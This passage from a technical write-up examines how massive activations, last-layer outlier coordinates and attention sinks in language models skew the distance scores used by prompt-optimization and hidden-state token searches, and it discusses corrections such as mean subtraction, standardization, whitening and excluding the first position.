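Newer models also have coordinates of the moderate kind. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for them in the last layer of eight models, using 50,000 pieces of Wikipedia text. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers, and Pythia-12B had 36 among its 5,120 coordinates. If each of those 36 were ten times the typical size and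 always had the same sign, two unrelated states would have a cosine of about 0.41.

Most of the last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, so a list of coordinates to exclude at one layer may be wrong for another.

### What happens when they change

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, at the layer where they first appear, made perplexity on Wikipedia text infinite and reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. When they instead set the massive activations to their average values, accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these values being large, but it seems to make almost no use of their small variations.

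Leaving a coordinate out of the search score doesn't remove it from the model. The collapse after zeroing massive activations is therefore no reason to keep them in the score, and the result with average values suggests that leaving them out would lose little.

The outliers in the last layer are different because their variations can carry information. Macocco and colleagues set these outliers to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

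| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In most of the models, the outliers raise the probability of common tokens such as "the", and the other coordinates counteract this when a rarer word fits better. A search that ignored the outliers could find a state that matches the target on all other coordinates but leads to different next-word predictions. This test replaced the outliers with zero rather than their averages, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from removing a constant that the model relies on.

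How much a coordinate affects a score is also a poor measure of how much it affects the model. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in the final layer of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. A researcher can't use size alone to decide which coordinates to drop.

### Corrections and what they lose

Subtracting the average state $\mu$ helps when a large coordinate is almost the same in every state. In the earlier example, if the average contains the 1,000, the cosine between two unrelated states drops from 0.996 to about 0. Squared error doesn't change, because $(h-\mu)-(t-\mu) = h-t$. Mean subtraction also doesn't change the variance, which is why it didn't help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. After the subtraction, cosine compares how two states differ from the average, so it becomes unstable for a state close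 to that average.

Standardization goes further and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Squared error then becomes

$$\sum_j \frac{(h_j-t_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

When Timkey and van Schijndel compared model similarities with human ratings of word similarity, standardization was the most successful correction. But it gives every coordinate equal weight, even if a coordinate barely varies and that variation is mostly noise. It also discards differences in scale that the model may use.

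The choice of reference tokens also matters. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of each 128-token text and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1 elsewhere. Over all tokens, its standard deviation is about 88, so dividing by it almost removes the coordinate from comparisons between tokens after the first. If the first tokens are excluded, the standard deviation is about 1, and any first token gets a standardized value of about 1,000. The statistics should come from the same kind of position as the search target.

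Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, describes it as transforming the vectors so that their covariance matrix is the identity. If $\Sigma$ is the original covariance matrix, squared error becomes $(h-t)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-t)$. This handles large directions that are spread over several coordinates, but it needs far more data than standardization. With 4,096 coordinates, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it isn't invertible with fewer than 4,097 states. It also magnifies weak directions, much as standardization magnifies coordinates that hardly vary.

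A few first-token states can distort such an estimate. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that massive activations are the main reason a text's hidden states appear to occupy only a few directions in the middle layers.

Removing the strongest directions is a less drastic alternative to whitening. Parupudi tested this on 19 models that turn text into vectors, by measuring how well cosine agreed with human labels for pairs of sentences. In the nine models where one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, removing the top ten directions raised the average rank correlation from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely helped. In the other ten models, removing the top ones lowered the correlation by 0.014, probably because those directions contained useful information. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing seven directions did little for the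 final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, so the right number has to be found by testing the layer in question.

Dropping individual coordinates is simpler and needs only a list of which ones to drop. It is probably the best option for massive activations that stay nearly constant, but dropping the last-layer outliers can discard part of what determines the next token.

A search can also keep the same states and change the distance. In Parupudi's nine models with concentrated variance, comparing the ranks of coordinates beat cosine by 0.053 at judging sentence similarity, and the sum of absolute differences beat it by 0.028. A search for a particular hidden state may reward different properties. Ranks give no useful gradient for shortlisting tokens, though a search could still use them to choose among finished candidates, whereas absolute differences do give a gradient. In the example where only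 one state has the large coordinate and the other coordinates are unrelated, the large coordinate accounts for 99% of squared error but only about 18% of the sum of absolute differences.

### What this means for actual searches

Nobody seems to have published a token search that compares results with and without any of these corrections, so the skew described in this section is calculated from measured activations rather than demonstrated by a search.

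Very large coordinates should matter least when the search is for an exact match. Any weighted squared error with positive weights is zero only when every coordinate matches, so outliers don't change which prompt is the right answer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* recovered up to 97.5% of prompts using plain mean squared error on GPT-2's last layer, even though Timkey and van Schijndel found that three coordinates supply 97% of the average cosine similarity there. The outliers may still have slowed the search or caused some of the failures.

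When no prompt can reach the target, the weight that the distance score gives each coordinate determines which prompt ranks closest. No prompt could reach the target in Akar's search for suffixes that reproduce a steered state, which summed raw squared errors. For Qwen3-1.7B, the search read layers 10, 13, 16 and 20 of 28. Layers in this range carry massive activations in the larger Qwen3 8B, and activations in Qwen3-1.7B reach 14,208. Whether massive activations affected Akar's results depends on whether the template tokens that the search read carry them.

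It would be easy to check by calculating each coordinate's share of the final loss,

$$\frac{(a_j-t_j)^2}{\|a-t\|^2},$$

where $a$ is the state that the suffix produces and $t$ is the target. If one or two coordinates account for most of the loss, the next step would be to drop or standardize them, repeat the search with the same seeds, and see whether the new suffixes produce German answers more often.

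## The token position that is read: attention sinks and the first token

Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, mainly the first, so whether they affect a search depends on which positions the search reads. The first position's hidden state also can't depend on anything later in the prompt, and in many models it barely depends on the first token either. This weak dependence on the first token is associated with attention sinks, which are token positions that receive much of the attention whatever their content.

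### Why attention collects there

An attention head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then outputs the weighted average of their value vectors, which it computes from the normalized hidden states. The softmax function makes the weights positive numbers that sum to 1. A head therefore has to assign the full weight even at a position where it has nothing useful to contribute.

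Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, discovered how much models rely on attention sinks while trying to run them on very long texts. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book to save memory, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. They think sinks form at the start because every later token can attend to the first tokens, which makes those tokens the easiest to train as sinks.

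The attention does little harm because the sink contributes almost nothing to the average. In Llama 3 8B, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. If it is close to zero, a head that gives the sink a weight of $A_1$ outputs approximately

$$(1 - A_1)\,\bar{v},$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average it would have produced without the sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this as an implicit gate. With $A_1 = 0.95$, the head is almost switched off.

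*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that is active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start token, a special token that many models expect before the text. The paper argues that such heads keep the states of different tokens from blending over many layers. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start token.

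### How little the first state depends on its token

The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1, and the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map. In Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this map turns nearly any token towards the direction that triggers massive activations. They tested every vocabulary item at the first position in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% acquired massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

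After that, the normalized state hardly changes from token to token or from layer to layer. *OrthoRank* (2025) compared normalized states across the layers of Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Once the sink had formed, the cosine similarity between its states at different layers stayed close to 1, while for other tokens it fell as the layers got farther apart.

Llama and Mistral normally put the same start token before every text, but in Qwen the first position holds whatever token the text begins with. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) examined Qwen heads that attend strongly to that position. In two of these heads, both in layer 5, the first token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of the head's output. A search that edits the first token of a Qwen prompt can therefore change later tokens' states through the sink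 as well as through the meaning of the text.

Attention sinks also appear with garbled prompts. The table gives the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3, which Gu and colleagues measured on 64-token texts.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
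| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0.0% |

A search that starts from random tokens will therefore usually have a sink from its first step.

### Scoring only the first position

If the model adds a start token and the search reads that token's state, every prompt gets the same score, and the gradient is zero for every token the search can edit.

Without a start token, the score depends on one editable token, so one can try every token in the vocabulary instead of running a search. EPO would be inefficient here because, with 12-token prompts, on average fewer than 3 of each prompt's 32 children would have a different activation from their parent. The fluency penalty would still rank the other children, so the output would be one optimized token followed by eleven fluent tokens unrelated to the target.

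*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions a competing account of sinks, in which the model stores information in them and retrieves it later. Even if this account is right, a sink at the first position can't store anything about the text that follows it.

### Taking the maximum over positions

A search that scores a prompt by its highest activation at any position can return the activation of the attention sink. How likely this is depends on the score.

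The raw projection is the most vulnerable target because the sink's state is so long. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations give the state a length of about 2,970. Its projection onto a random unit vector typically has a magnitude of about 46 and is positive half the time. States in this model have an average length of 44 across layers. If a search reached a cosine of 0.1 at an ordinary token of that length, as the earlier estimate for Pythia-12B suggests it might, the projection there would be 4.4. The sink's projection would be larger than this for about 46% of random directions. For about 17%, it would exceed 44, the projection of an average-length state that pointed exactly along the target.

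Normalizing the state first removes most of this advantage, unless the direction has a lot of weight on the massive coordinates, as with a difference of means that picked up some of their variation. In LLaMA2-7B, the sink's normalized projection on such a direction could reach 64.

An SAE latent can also mislead the search because its encoder may never have been trained on start tokens. Suppose a latent has an activation of 30 at the start token and between 0 and 12 everywhere else. Every prompt scores 30, and the gradient is zero for all editable tokens, so EPO would return whatever text is most fluent. If the corpus maximum of 12 came from ordinary tokens only, that text would appear to activate the latent 2.5 times as strongly as anything in the corpus.

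The easiest way to notice this is to record which position had the maximum activation. If it is always the first position, or if all prompts have exactly the same activation, the search has found a property of the position rather than the text.

### Taking the average over positions

When the score is the mean of one number per token, a start token with a constant activation adds the same amount to every prompt of the same length, so it doesn't change their ranking. It can change the ranking of prompts of different lengths, because it adds more to the mean of a shorter prompt. In the example with an activation of 30, the start token adds 2.5 to the mean over 12 positions but only 0.23 to the mean over 128. A search could improve its score by shortening the prompt, and a 12-token prompt would have an unfair advantage over a 128-token passage from a corpus.

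Averaging the hidden states and then taking a cosine is much worse. Suppose two texts share a sink state of length 2,970, and all their other states are unrelated and have length 44. Ideally, the cosine between the two averages would be about 0.

| Positions in each text | Cosine between the two averages |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.998 |
| 128 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 |

Even at 1,000 tokens, the one position the texts share has more influence than the 999 where they differ. At 12 tokens, the search can barely improve its score.

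With squared error, the sink cancels if both averages include it and cover the same number of positions. If the target is an average over 128 positions and the prompt has 12, the sink contributes about 23 to the norm of the target and 248 to the norm of the prompt's average. This difference adds about 50,000 to the squared error, compared with roughly 160 from all the other tokens. No edit to the text can remove this error, because the start token isn't editable.

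These effects of maxima and averages are calculated from measured activations. Nobody seems to have published a token search that compares results with and without the first position.

### Repeated tokens can become sinks

Reading a later position doesn't always avoid the sink state, because other tokens can also acquire it. The clearest case is a prompt that has no start token and repeats one token many times. Every position then has the same value vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so attention gives every copy the same output as the first. The MLP block processes each position separately, so every copy stays identical to the first through every layer.

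Gu and colleagues prove that copies of a repeated token have identical activations in models whose position encoding affects only the attention weights, such as Llama and Mistral. All the copies have massive activations and share the attention, so the sink rate in the last column of the paper's results falls to zero. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each token's embedding, so its copies aren't identical.

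A start token or other text before the repetitions changes the states of the first copies, but the effect fades in later ones. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the number of repetitions grows, the state of the last copy converges to the state the token would have on its own. The prefix has a fixed length, so its share of the attention shrinks towards zero.

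They were trying to explain why language models that are asked to repeat a word many times sometimes start producing unrelated text, including memorized training data. In Llama 2 7B, they traced the long states to two neurons in an early layer. Setting these to zero greatly reduced the lengths at both the start token and the repeated tokens, which is good evidence that the same mechanism produces both. The number of repetitions needed to create a sink varied a lot:

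| Model | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

Some tokens, such as "Another" and "dust", didn't become sinks in Llama 2. Since almost every token has massive activations when it comes first, the theorem suggests these would eventually become sinks too, but perhaps only after far more repetitions.

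Exact repetition isn't always necessary. Yona and colleagues found that heads in the first layer of Llama 2 specialize in different groups of tokens, and that two tokens from the same group can be enough if there is no start token. After an early layer, the second token's state was 90% as long as the first's in the input "Sch Com" and 75% as long in "elements description". Both second-token states were far longer than ordinary states.

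### Could a search exploit this?

Yona and colleagues didn't run a token search, so whether one would produce attention sinks can only be inferred from how searches score prompts. A search can favor sinks if its score rewards hidden states with large norms, as a raw projection or an SAE latent's encoder projection can, and if the sink's direction also scores well on the target.

With a start token, the searches covered so far probably can't use repetition, because their prompts are mostly 12 to 36 tokens long and the four models above need at least 450 repetitions.

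Without a start token, 12 copies of one token are enough to produce the first-position state at the last position of a Llama prompt. The search would have to build up this repetition one swap at a time, and it might get stuck. But Yona and colleagues found that states grow gradually longer as a token is repeated, so each additional copy could raise the score a little. The fluency penalty wouldn't prevent this, because repeated text is easy for a model to predict. ContextBench excludes prompts with a cross-entropy below 3, which should remove most cases. Pairs like "Sch Com" would be harder to catch, because they produce the state with only two tokens and look like ordinary search output.

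Punctuation tokens may also become sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that periods and line breaks can attend mainly to themselves in early layers, which puts them in nearly the same situation as a first token. Sinks can form at later positions for other reasons too. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found sinks at later positions in a Llama-based speech recognition model. From layer 2 on, their states pointed almost the same way as the start token's. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes another class of later sinks, found in certain models, as fundamentally different from the one at the start token.

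So leaving out the first position isn't enough. A search could also leave out any position where the hidden state's norm is more than, say, ten times the median for that layer. This would also catch repeated tokens and punctuation with such large norms, wherever they occur.

### Leaving out the start token

The makers of SAEs already leave out such positions. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) excludes start tokens, end tokens and padding from the training data, and leaves out special tokens when measuring how well the SAEs work. For the SAEs trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, it excludes the whole prefix that marks the user's turn, because the prefix's tokens have much longer states and are the same in every document.

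A search on these latents should leave out the same positions, since the latents weren't trained on them. Gemma Scope's input scaling doesn't help with this, because it divides all states at a given location in the model by one fixed number. A state 50 times as long as the others is still 50 times as long after scaling.

Reading one fixed position avoids the problems with taking a maximum or an average over positions. Cardoso and colleagues read the last token, and Akar read the template tokens that follow the user's text. Both choices exclude the first position from the score, but that position still affects the computation because later tokens attend to it.

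That is a reason to put a constant prefix before the editable text, as Shabalin and colleagues did with the usual chat prefix, so that the search can't edit the sink. One fixed token may not be enough. In the long-text experiments of Xiao and colleagues, keeping one initial token lowered Pythia-12B's perplexity from 21.6 to 12.0, and keeping more brought no improvement. Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 11.9 with one token and 9.6 with four. Xiao and colleagues think that models trained without a consistent first token learn to spread the sink over several positions.

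A prefix also changes how far the effects of each edit spread. Barbero and colleagues replaced one word in a Gemma 7B prompt, for example "greatest" with "best", and tracked how the states of other tokens changed. The effects spread much further when they removed the start token. Each swap therefore has larger side effects in a search without a start token, and the resulting prompts may not work once the start token is restored.

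### Models with weaker sinks

If attention sinks form because they let a head turn off its output, a model with a direct way to turn off that output shouldn't form them. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the attention output by a gate computed from the current token's state. Models with this gate showed no attention sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several kinds of gate and other changes in the models they trained from scratch. The sink ratio is again the share of heads that attend strongly to the first token.

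| Change to the model | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate for each channel of the output | **4.5%** | 202 |
| Gate for each head | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate for all heads | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate for each channel that ignores the input | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Normalization of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| Tanh-based function instead of normalization | 61.0% | **153** |

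Perplexity was between 9.8 and 10.2 in every row, so none of these changes made the model noticeably worse. The models in the last two rows have strong sinks without very large activations. They should be nearly as safe as the gated models for most search scores, because a sink distorts a maximum or an average through the norm of its state, not the attention it receives. But in all of the models, the first token's state can't depend on later tokens.

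Removing softmax also prevents attention sinks, at least in small models. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, in which the weights don't have to sum to 1.

Among open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention in their full-attention layers. The activation listed earlier for Qwen3.5-9B is far smaller than the one for Qwen3-8B. The gate may be part of the reason, but most layers in Qwen3.5-9B use linear attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

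OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead give each head a learned sink that isn't tied to any token. With this design, the first token can still be the main sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when MiniMax tried it, the learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final model. A model can also have both a learned sink and massive activations, as the earlier figures for gpt-oss-20b show.

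The token searches covered so far used GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Llama and earlier Qwen models, none of which has these gates. Running the same search on a gated model and an otherwise identical ungated one would show how much of the result comes from the attention sink.
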